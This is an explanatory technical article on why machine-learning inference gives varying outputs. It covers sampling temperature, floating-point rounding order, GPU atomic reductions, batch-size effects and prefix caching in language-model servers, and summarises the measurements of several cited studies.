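# Non-determinism in machine-learning inference: causes, safety consequences and how it is bounded

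## What does it mean for a deployed model to be non-deterministic?

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, and it is non-deterministic when the output varies even though the input appears to be the same. A chatbot can give two different answers to one question, and a car's vision system can detect a pedestrian on one replay of a recorded drive and miss the same pedestrian on the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, because designers build a random choice into most language models. The rest comes from rounding in the arithmetic, noise in sensors, the order and timing of inputs, and changes that developers make after release. The variation matters for safety because engineers rely on a system to behave as it did when they tested it.

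The output y of any such system depends on five things:

y = F(x, θ, s, c, r)

| Symbol | Meaning | In a car's vision system | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | input | the pixels of the current frame | the message the user has just sent |
| θ | weights, the numbers that training sets | the detector's weights | the language model's weights |
| s | state, what the system carries over from earlier inputs | objects tracked in earlier frames | the conversation so far |
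| c | computing conditions | chip, software version, order of the arithmetic | the same, plus the other requests on the server |
| r | random draw | usually none | the number that selects the next word |

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on language-model agents, describes the output of a single model call as a deterministic function of five things: the weights, the text that reaches the model, the procedure for choosing words, the numerical environment and the state of the random-number generator. If all five stay the same, so does the output. An observer sees non-determinism when one of them changes without the observer knowing of it or counting it as a change.

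### Deterministic with respect to what?

A claim of determinism is ambiguous unless it specifies what must stay fixed. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs that most large models run on, offers three determinism settings in one of its programming libraries for reductions, operations that combine many numbers into one, usually a sum. The loosest setting doesn't guarantee that repeated runs will give the same result. The default gives bit-for-bit identical results as long as the input, the GPU and the launch configuration (how the program divides its work among threads) stay the same. The strictest also gives identical results on different GPUs. A programmer could call either of the last two settings "deterministic", but only the strictest would keep a product's results the same after a move to a newer GPU.

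Guarantees for whole software frameworks are weaker. *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms. It also does not guarantee them between a CPU and a GPU, even when the random seeds match.

The list of things held fixed also differs between the operator and the user. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, considers a server that handles many users' requests at once. If the operator replays the same set of requests, the server produces the same outputs, so the operator can fairly call it deterministic. A user who sends one prompt twice cannot control the other requests, which are part of the input for the operator but a hidden part of c for the user. The number of other requests varies,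 and most serving software lacks batch invariance, the property that the output for one request does not depend on how many others the server processes with it, so the user can get different outputs from the same prompt.

Some guarantees fall between the operator's and the one a user would like. *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable language-model serving, distinguishes determinism across runs from position invariance, under which a request gets the same output wherever it sits in the batch, provided that the total batch size does not change.

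Commercial providers don't guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI lets developers send a seed with a request and returns a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of its servers. When the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, the company expects outputs to be mostly identical, with a small chance of a difference. Microsoft is less optimistic in its documentation of the same two controls, telling developers that some variability is "not uncommon" even when both match. Thinking Machines' explanation would account for at least some of this variability, since two requests can run on an identical configuration but be processed alongside different requests.

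### Platform, data and model

Hu and Prakash (2024), in *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems*, sort the causes of non-determinism into platform, data and model. The platform is the hardware and software that run the model. Their example is CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, where a result can depend on the order in which threads execute. In atomic addition, for instance, threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. The data category covers noise in real-world inputs, which makes the outputs vary. The model category covers every change to the weights after release, from periodic replacement to online learning, in which the weights change in response to data the system receives in service. They warn that when a model changes over time, the difference between one trial and the next has no bound.

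The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Both authors work for SiMa.ai, which makes chips for embedded machine learning and sponsored the paper. They measure none of the effects they list, so their division is a convenient way to sort causes but is not evidence of how large each effect is.

Hu and Prakash also write, under data, that a model's behaviour will differ with the sequence in which new data enters. They mean new *training* data, and the two works they cite are about training. The order of training data affects θ. A frozen model's weights do not change after release, so the order of the inputs it receives cannot change θ, although it can still affect the model's behaviour through the state s.

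In the formula, platform corresponds to c, data to x and model to θ. Noise in x does not fit the scheme well, because Hu and Prakash define a deterministic system as one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Two photographs of one street, taken a tenth of a second apart, are different inputs, so a deterministic model may classify them differently. This would look erratic to the driver, who sees one street, but an engineer who replays either stored photograph gets the same answer every time.

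The division also has no separate place for state or for deliberate random draws, both of which are important in language models. Hydari and Iqbal partly fill this gap with a six-layer scheme for agents, which are programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. The layers are, in order, the choice of each word, the server, the assembly of the prompt, the surrounding program, the tools and the final business outcome. Fixing a random seed controls only the choice of words, so a web page or database record can still change between two runs.

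### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling picks at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

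pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate it with a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next steps. Each step keeps its score throughout, and only T changes from one column of probabilities to the next:

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
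|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent does something other than look up the order in about 36% of runs. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the rate of outright denials from about 0.1% to about 8%. As the temperature T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.

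Even stochastic sampling is repeatable in principle. The computer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number in the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. A generator that starts from the same seed produces the same series of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gives both the same seed. With sampling on and everything running on an ordinary processor, the two copies should write the same text.

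Users of commercial services often cannot switch variation off. Anthropic's developer reference, in its *Method* entry on temperature, describes the setting as the amount of randomness injected into a response and warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Some newer models no longer accept the setting at all. OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that any temperature a developer sends to Claude Sonnet 5 is ignored. Where users can fix the seed, outputs can still vary. *CoRun* (2026), which presents another system for repeatable serving, notes that one prompt can yield different token sequences even when the sampling settings and seed are held constant. The remaining variation is unintended, and much of it begins with rounding.

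### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most numbers in neural networks in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. It can store 1000 (1.00 × 10³) and 1010 (1.01 × 10³), but nothing in between. Now add 1000, 4 and 4 in two ways:

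- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first addition gives 1004, which rounds to 1000. The second gives 1004 again, which again rounds to 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first addition gives exactly 8. The second gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, but floating-point addition is not. The machine followed its rounding rule correctly both times, and neither answer equals the true sum, 1008.

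Three digits is a realistic level of precision. The bfloat16 format, common in language-model serving, keeps eight significant binary digits, which is fewer than three decimal ones, so the next number it can store after 1024 is 1032. More precise formats reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. Thinking Machines took eight ordinary Python numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

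The same additions in the same order give the same bits, so rounding alone introduces no randomness. Results vary only if the order changes, which can happen with the timing of threads, the number of requests in a batch or the choice of software routine. PyTorch, for example, contains several interchangeable routines for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. These routines add numbers in different orders, so PyTorch does not guarantee matching bits between them, even for the same inputs in the same format.

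### Margins and flips

Most of these differences have no visible effect, because the system's last step is often a choice between options. The margin, g = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, is the gap between the scores of the model's first and second choices. In the customer-support example it is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, so a rounding difference of 0.01 cannot change which option scores highest. It could if the top two scores were 2.500 and 2.498. A flip is a change in the final decision, such as a class label, a token or a refusal, between two runs that should agree. If rounding can move any score by at most ε, the worst case lowers the top score by ε and raises the second by ε, so no flip can occur while g is greater than 2ε.

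*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how flips relate to margins in a small language model with about half a billion weights. It compared 32,640 next-token predictions made with each text processed alone against the same predictions made in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of them, or 0.19%. All 62 had a margin below 0.05. Only 1,405 predictions had margins that small, and more than 95% of those did not flip. As a control, the researchers repeated the run with each text processed alone, and nothing changed. Flips are also rare in larger models. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found them in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models on mathematics and programming problems.

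Per-token flip rates understate the effect on a whole answer. The model computes each token from the text so far, so after one flip the two runs have different inputs and can diverge entirely. Chu and colleagues measured a flip rate of 0.48% for one eight-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. If flips occurred independently at that rate, a 200-token answer would have about a 62% chance of containing at least one. This is only a rough estimate, because real flips cluster where the top candidate tokens have nearly equal scores.

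In sampling with a fixed seed, a tiny change in the probabilities slightly shifts the boundaries between neighbouring stretches of the interval, so the selected token changes only if u is very close to a boundary. When the output is a number, such as an estimated distance to the car ahead, the small difference remains in the output. It changes a decision only if a later threshold, such as the distance at which the brakes engage, lies between the two values.

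### Determinism, accuracy and robustness

Whether a model is deterministic is separate from whether its answers are right. A deterministic, frozen detector that mistakes a particular shadowed stop sign for a billboard will repeat the mistake on every replay. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty encountered this distinction while training a model to flip less. Their early method penalised a narrow gap between the *correct* token and its highest-scoring alternative. When the model ranked another token first, training raised the correct one until the two nearly tied, and the median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625. They then widened the gap between the model's top two tokens, regardless of which was correct.

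A deterministic classifier with a 2% error rate is either always right or always wrong on a given image. The 2% is the share of images it gets wrong, not the chance that it fails each time it sees a particular one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, calls machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". This refers to learning from data, in systems that stop learning before they enter service, and the paper leaves floating-point effects largely outside its scope. The description is compatible with a finished model that gives bit-identical outputs whenever it receives the same input.

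Determinism is different from robustness, which Delseny and colleagues treat as a challenge in its own right. A robust detector still finds the pedestrian when a few pixels of the input change. A deterministic detector gives the same output for identical inputs, but a speck of dirt on the lens may still change its answer.

Predictability is a separate property, although Hu and Prakash include it in their definition of a deterministic system. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, always returns the same string for the same file, but nobody can predict the string without computing it. The same is often true of large neural networks. Conversely, a system can vary and still be predictable enough to use. Suppose a braking controller's commanded deceleration differs by 0.01 metres per second squared between replays, and the safety analysis tolerates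 a deviation of 0.2. The controller fails any test of bitwise repeatability but stays well within its safe limits, provided that the engineers can show that the variation never exceeds the tolerance.

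## How does GPU thread scheduling change a model's output?

A GPU adds up a long list of numbers by dividing it among thousands of threads, separate streams of instructions that run at the same time. If the program combines the threads' results in whatever order they finish, the rounding, and therefore the sum, can differ between runs. Of the five things that determine a model's output, only the computing conditions change between these runs.

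*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in plain sums, PyTorch operations and a small neural network. Much the same group published a follow-up in 2025 on whether the effect changes a model's decisions. On both papers, two of the six authors worked for Groq, which makes an inference chip that competes with GPUs and has no variation of this kind. The others came from universities, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

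### A parallel sum, step by step

A GPU program, called a kernel, groups its threads into blocks. The GPU's scheduler starts each block when a processor is free, so blocks can finish in a different order on each run. Threads within a block can wait for one another, but a kernel has no simple way to make all its blocks wait at the same point.

Suppose three blocks each have eight numbers to add. In each block:

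1. Four threads add the first number to the fifth, the second to the sixth, and so on, which leaves four sums.
2. Two threads add those sums in pairs, which leaves two.
3. One thread adds the last two, which gives the block's partial sum.

The threads wait for one another after each step, so the additions within a block always happen in the same order, following a fixed tree.

The program must then combine the three partial sums, and the simplest way is atomic addition. Each block adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. "Atomic" means that the GPU reads the total, adds to it and writes it back as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two blocks could read the same total and one contribution would be lost. Atomic addition ensures that each partial sum is counted exactly once, but it does not control the order in which they are added.

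If the partial sums are 1000, 4 and 4, the three-digit machine from the previous section gives 1000 when the block with 1000 finishes first and 1010 when it finishes last.

A fixed-order reduction avoids this. Each block writes its partial sum into its own numbered slot and adds one to a shared counter. The block that brings the counter to three is the last to finish, so it adds up the slots in numerical order. The blocks still update the counter in order of arrival, but this order doesn't affect the count because adding whole numbers needs no rounding. A different block may do the final addition in each run, but it always adds the same numbers in the same order.

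If 1000 is in the first slot, the fixed order always gives 1000. The true sum is 1008, so this repeatable result is less accurate than the 1010 that atomic addition sometimes gives.

CPUs have the same problem when several threads compute a sum together. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one such sum ten times on a CPU and got five distinct totals, which differed only around the sixteenth significant digit. When they forced the threads to add in order, all ten totals matched.

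### How far apart two sums can be

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of dot products. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the results. For lists of length n, the standard error bound is

|computed − exact| ≤ γ Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, with γ = nu / (1 − nu)

where u is the largest relative error that a single rounding can introduce. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

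The bound comes from counting roundings. The computer rounds each product once when it multiplies and again at every addition that includes it. No order of addition puts a product through more than n − 1 additions, so the computer rounds it at most n times. Each rounding multiplies the result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, and n such factors multiplied together differ from 1 by at most γ. The bound therefore holds for every order, provided that nu is less than 1 and no number becomes too large or too small for the format.

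For n = 1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and so is γ, because dividing by 1 − nu barely changes the value. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10, any computed result lies within 0.0006 of the exact one. The results from two orders can fall on opposite sides of the exact one, so they can differ by up to 0.0012, or 2γ Σ|xᵢyᵢ|.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the exact answer. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the answer may be close to zero while the possible error stays at 0.0006. If the bound lets each of a classifier's scores change by up to 0.0012 between runs, the predicted class can change only when the top two scores are less than 0.0024 apart. This threshold accounts for one dot product per score, and differences from earlier layers would add to it.

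Adding the products in a tree makes the worst-case rounding error much smaller. With 1,000 products, each passes through about ten additions instead of up to 999, and γ falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

Actual differences are usually far below the bound, because upward and downward rounding errors partly cancel. Shanmugavelu and colleagues shuffled lists of random numbers and compared their sums in 64-bit arithmetic. For a million numbers drawn from a bell curve, the bound allows sums taken in two different orders to differ by about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The largest difference they list is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Even a difference that small could matter in scientific computing. Some tests for the quantum-chemistry program CP2K have tolerances as tight as 10⁻¹⁴, so a correct program could fail them.

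They also found that, for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, the largest relative difference grew with the square root of the list's length, much more slowly than the bound. The differences followed a bell curve when blocks computed partial sums first and combined them by atomic addition, but not when every thread added its number directly to the shared total. The researchers could not explain the second pattern because NVIDIA does not publish how its scheduler works. An engineer who assumed a bell curve in that case could misjudge how often large differences occur.

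### What a fixed order costs for a plain sum

The same study timed several ways of adding about 4.2 million numbers on three data-centre GPUs, the V100 and GH200 from NVIDIA and the MI250X from AMD. These are the times in milliseconds for 100 sums:

| GPU | Every number by atomic addition | Partial sums, then atomic addition | Partial sums, then a fixed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 872 | 6.46 | 6.47 |
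| GH200 | 739 | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| MI250X | not tested | 6.39 | 6.55 |

Using atomic addition for every number is more than a hundred times slower, because the threads have to update the total one at a time. Once the blocks have computed partial sums, adding those sums in a fixed tree takes between 0.2% and 8% longer than adding them atomically. On the AMD chip, the fastest method also used a fixed order. It sent the partial sums to the CPU and took 6.28 milliseconds. Shanmugavelu and colleagues concluded that programmers have no good reason to use atomic addition for a plain sum. A plain sum is an easy case, though, because the numbers that go into the total are known in advance.

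### The operations and models affected

In some operations, the destination of each number is known only at run time. PyTorch's `index_add` takes a list of values and a list of destinations, and adds each value to the output at its destination. If three values have the same destination, three threads may add them in any order. `scatter_reduce` works similarly but can also compute other summaries, such as a mean or a maximum. The order affects only summaries that involve rounding, so it doesn't change a maximum. Transposed convolution, which image models use to turn a small grid of numbers into a larger one, spreads each input value over a patch of the output. Neighbouring patches overlap, so several contributions must be added at the same point.

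Graph neural networks rely on these operations more than most models. Their input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations or atoms joined by chemical bonds. Each layer updates every node's numbers using a sum or mean of its neighbours' numbers. The neighbours have no natural order, and popular software combines their numbers with `scatter_reduce` or `index_add`. A language model's outputs can also vary on a busy server, but more because of how requests are grouped than because of races between threads.

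Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the operations that PyTorch's documentation lists as non-deterministic, using 10,000 runs on an NVIDIA H100 and a range of sizes and settings. Nine of the operations gave outputs that varied between runs. In each operation's worst setting, the outputs of two runs differed by an average of about 5 parts in a million for `index_add`, 4.5 for two-dimensional transposed convolution and 3.4 for `scatter_reduce`.

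Six of the nine operations, including `index_add` and `scatter_reduce`, showed no variation in at least one setting. Input size was the main factor, because a larger input gives threads more chances to run in a different order. For `scatter_reduce` on 2,000 numbers, between 0.5% and 1% of the output values usually differed between runs, while on the largest inputs nearly all of them did. A developer who checked only small examples could easily conclude that the operation was deterministic.

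The documentation was not fully reliable either. When the researchers asked for the deterministic version of `scatter_reduce`, PyTorch returned an error.

### Training and inference in a graph network

To see how these differences affect a whole model, Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a two-layer network of a common type, GraphSAGE, on the Cora dataset. Cora contains 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links, and the network has to assign each paper to one of seven subjects. The only non-deterministic operation was `index_add`, which they could switch to a fixed order. They created 1,000 models under each of four conditions and compared the outputs:

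| Training | Inference | Average relative difference | Share of output values that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Fixed order | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed order | Varying order | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% |
| Varying order | Fixed order | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| Varying order | Varying order | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |

When the additions were done in a fixed order throughout, every run was identical, which confirms that their order caused the variation. Training contributed more than inference. The combined effect is close to what independent errors of 2.6 and 4.3 would produce, √(2.6² + 4.3²) or about 5.0. The shares in the last column varied widely, with standard deviations larger than their averages.

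The row with fixed-order training and varying-order inference applies to a frozen model in service. In that row, about one output value in eight differed between runs, by a few parts in a million. When the order varies during training, a developer cannot rebuild the same model. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 models had different weights, although they fitted the data about equally well.

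The study did not report whether any paper's predicted subject changed. Differences of a few parts in a million would flip only a near-tie.

### Runtimes on a GPU and on Groq's chip

Groq's chip avoids races because its software schedules every operation, cycle by cycle, before the program starts. Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared it with an H100 on two operations and on the whole GraphSAGE network:

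| Task | H100, varying order | H100, fixed order | Groq chip, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `index_add` | 12.8 µs | 161 µs | 12.0 µs |
| `scatter_reduce`, sum | 30.2 µs | not available | 10.5 µs |
| `scatter_reduce`, mean | 74.9 µs | not available | 28.9 µs |
| GraphSAGE inference | 2.17 ms | 3.92 ms | 0.066 ms |

On the GPU, fixing the order made `index_add` almost 13 times slower, but made the whole inference only 1.8 times slower. Training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. A plain sum slowed only slightly, so the slowdown from a fixed order depends heavily on the operation.

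The Groq chip ran the network about 33 times faster than the quicker GPU version, but this comparison deserves more caution than the rest of the study. The tests on both chips took place in Groq's laboratory, and no outside group repeated them for the paper. The tests also timed a small network on a single input, which tends to suit a chip designed for quick single answers better than a GPU designed to process many inputs together. The times for individual operations exclude the time spent moving data to and from the chip. The finding that the GPU's outputs vary does not depend on any of these timings.

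### From different numbers to different decisions

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, asked whether the order of additions can change a classification. They started with a very simple classifier, which computes one dot product of 1,000 terms and outputs yes or no depending on whether the result is above a threshold.

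They took inputs exactly on the threshold and moved them away from it in steps of 10⁻¹². At each distance, they ran the classifier 1,000 times on an H100. They also computed the result under a large set of orderings that they imposed. The classification stopped flipping 700 steps from the threshold in the real runs, but only at 2,400 steps under the imposed orderings.

For inputs between 700 and 2,400 steps away, 1,000 repeated runs produced no flip, although some possible ordering would have caused one. The experiment gives some reason to think a GPU might use such an ordering. When other work ran on the same GPU, flips appeared at distances where repeated runs alone had produced none, though not at 2,400.

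The limit of 2,400 may be too low. The researchers gave one term a large weight and the other 999 equal small weights. They say this reduces the number of orderings to try from 1,000! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000) to 1,000. But terms with equal weights still differ when their inputs differ, so the 1,000 orderings seem to be a sample rather than the full set.

The absolute distances are also puzzling, because the paper reports a spread of about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ across orderings in 64-bit arithmetic. If the inputs had a standard deviation of 1, the error bound would limit the difference between any two orderings' results to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Either the inputs were far larger or the arithmetic was less precise. The gap between 700 and 2,400 is informative in both cases, since the two sets of results come from the same set-up.

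### Flips in a graph network

The 2025 paper then tested a ten-layer GraphSAGE network on 500 papers from Cora. The researchers trained 100 copies and ran each 10,000 times on the same inputs, counting a paper as misclassified if even one run got it wrong. They repeated the test with other work running on the GPU, and they used a search method to look for harmful orderings. They also tried inputs with small changes, some random and some adversarial, meaning chosen deliberately to cause mistakes. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 500 in four of the 21 conditions:

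| Input | Fixed order | Ordinary repeated runs | Other work on the GPU | Search for harmful orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Random noise, strength 0.0001 | 405 | 405 | 405 | 405 |
| Random noise, strength 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| Targeted change, strength 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

With unchanged inputs, about two in 500 classifications therefore flipped when the GPU had other work, and three flipped under the search method. Ordinary repeated runs had no visible effect on the average, which matched the fixed-order average to the nearest whole paper in all 21 conditions, even when a single wrong run in 10,000 counted as a failure.

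In eight of the 21 conditions, neither other work nor the search method changed the average. One of the eight is random noise of strength 0.0001. This is odd, because two or three papers flipped with no noise at all, and noise that weak should hardly alter the margins. The linear classifier is good evidence for the paper's general claim that a different order of additions can by itself cause a misclassification, but the size of the effect in real networks is much less certain.

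According to the abstract in the programme of Euro-Par 2025, the parallel-computing conference that accepted the paper, standard tests can overestimate a model's robustness to adversarial inputs by "up to 4.6%". Shanmugavelu and colleagues link this figure to the targeted change of strength 0.01 with other work on the GPU. In their table, that condition reduces correct answers from 316 to 303, a drop equal to 2.6% of the 500 papers or 4.1% of the 316 originally correct. No other condition with added work gives 4.6% by either calculation. The abstract they revised in August 2025 has "up to 4.6" without a percent sign, which leaves the unit unclear. A drop of two or three percentage points is the safer reading.

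The paper's "worst case" is a heuristic estimate produced by a search method. The method gradually adjusts the order of additions to increase the model's error, much as training adjusts weights to reduce it, and then converts the result into a valid ordering. This search can miss a more harmful ordering, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not guarantee finding a misclassification. It can also return an ordering that no real GPU would produce. The true worst case could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate. A proven limit would require a calculation like the error bound, which covers every order but is usually far too pessimistic.

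### Sharing a GPU and limiting its power

Shanmugavelu and colleagues also recorded the order in which blocks made their atomic additions and compared the orders from different runs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. Even with nothing else running on the GH200, τ ranged from 0.31 to 0.70 across repeated runs of the same sum, and was most often about 0.66. At 0.66, about one pair of blocks in six changes places between two runs.

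Comparing runs on an otherwise idle GPU with runs that shared the GPU gave a similar range, 0.32 to 0.73, but the values clustered around two peaks instead of one. Sharing the GPU therefore changed which orderings were likely more than it changed how different the orderings were overall. The V100 showed a narrower range and a more complicated distribution, so results from one GPU model do not apply to another.

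Cloud companies often divide one GPU among several customers. The GH200 can be split into up to seven parts, and the researchers tested six configurations. Block orders were more alike in small partitions than in large ones, probably because fewer processors leave fewer ways for blocks to overtake one another. Data centres also limit a GPU's power to save energy, which slows the chip, but this made no significant difference to the order.

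A test on a dedicated GPU may therefore not cover the orderings that occur when the same model runs on a shared one. Cloud customers often cannot check, because providers seldom disclose what else runs on the hardware. The same concern could apply to a car whose single GPU runs several networks at once, but both papers tested only data-centre chips, not embedded systems.

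## Why can the same prompt get different answers when sampling is switched off?

At temperature 0, a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, so a repeated prompt should return the same text, but on a busy server it often doesn't. The common explanation is that threads finish in a different order on each run, so the sums round differently, and the rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying order of additions to thread scheduling, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account.

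In September 2025, Thinking Machines accepted the rounding part of this explanation but argued that the thread part is wrong for language models. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results, although many threads were running at once. The timing of threads matters only where a program uses atomic addition. The forward pass, the series of operations that turns a prompt into scores, normally uses none, because there are usually enough separate sums to give each processor its own. When there are not, adding the partial results in a fixed order takes little extra time. *LLM-42* likewise reports that forward-pass kernels do not use atomic reductions.

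A later experiment supports the objection. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of caching in language-model servers, ran 80 multi-step tasks twice on each of ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. The server handled one request at a time and did not reuse work from earlier requests. All 277,280 tokens and their reported probabilities matched between the two runs. Thread races in the forward pass would probably have caused some differences.

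### How server load changes the arithmetic

A server processes many requests together to make better use of the GPU. It admits new requests and releases finished ones between steps, as *CoRun* describes, so the batch size can change in the middle of an answer. The way the GPU software divides its sums depends partly on batch size. A different division groups the additions differently, which changes how the results round.

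Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplying the first row on its own. The two results for that row should be equal, but they differed by up to 1,669. The test used values as large as 1,000, so the absolute values of the products in each sum add up to about two billion, and the difference is less than a millionth of that total. The difference is the same on every run.

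Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers, and batch size affects each of them. Normalisation keeps the numbers that represent a token at a similar overall size. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

where x₁ to x_d are the token's numbers and wᵢ is a learned weight. With a large batch, each processor can add up all the squares for one token before it takes the next, always in the same order. A small batch would leave most processors idle, so fast software splits each token's sum among several of them and then combines the partial sums.

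Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. The software cuts the output into rectangular tiles, and one processor computes all the dot products in a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers gives only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. In that case, the software may cut each dot product into segments and then add the segment totals, a method called split-K.

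Batch size also affects which instructions the software uses. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, have different instructions for different block sizes, and each instruction may add numbers in a different order. For a batch of one request, the fastest programs usually don't use tensor cores.

These differences are rarely enough to change the highest score on their own. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random vectors alone and in batches of 16. The outputs differed slightly, but the highest value stayed in the same position in all 10,000 trials. But each trial was a single multiplication on random numbers, and a language model performs many in succession for every token.

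Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. When a model generates text, each request supplies only one new token per step, which gives the GPU little to do in parallel. The software therefore splits the earlier tokens into groups, for example 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250, and divides the groups among processors. The number of groups depends on how much other work the GPU has.

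How a server splits up a single prompt can also affect the result. Suppose the software handles tokens in blocks of 32. If it processes 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If it has already stored results for 80 of them and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. Each block produces a partial sum, and adding five of these can round differently from adding four.

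What other users wrote doesn't affect a token's result. According to *LLM-42*, the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation are position-invariant, so the result depends on the size of the batch but not on the token's position in it. When several GPUs share a model, they must also add their partial results together. With ring all-reduce, a common method for this, the result also depends on position. Thinking Machines expects the same dependence on load in servers that run on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

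### One prompt, 1,000 answers

Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0. There were 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token they diverged, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Further differences appeared later. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

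That last result is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because changing how the kernels divide their sums removed all the variation. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one prompt on one model. It would probably be lower for short answers and higher for long ones.

A single flip has such a large effect because the two runs have different inputs from then on. Once "Queens" is in the text, attention uses it in computing every later token, so later tokens can change even where one token had been much more likely than the others. If the flipped token begins a refusal, the user may get no answer.

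Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington measured this in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then repeated them on a server receiving six requests per second. Each answer had 512 tokens. In most of the 80 pairs of answers they show, the two agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. This measure probably exaggerates the change in meaning, because one extra word shifts the position of every later token, even if the wording is otherwise identical.

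### When the server reuses earlier work

The same prompt can get different answers even when a server handles only one request at a time. Many servers use prefix caching, which stores the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. This saves a lot of work for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Reusing results changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which may change how the software groups its additions.

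*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect on the 80 tasks, in which a model uses simulated tools over several turns. Turning on prefix caching changed the model's sequence of outputs in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and software. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the outputs repeated exactly. The server was therefore deterministic for a given cache state, but users cannot normally see or set that state. The researchers did not trace individual kernels, so the link to grouping is their interpretation.

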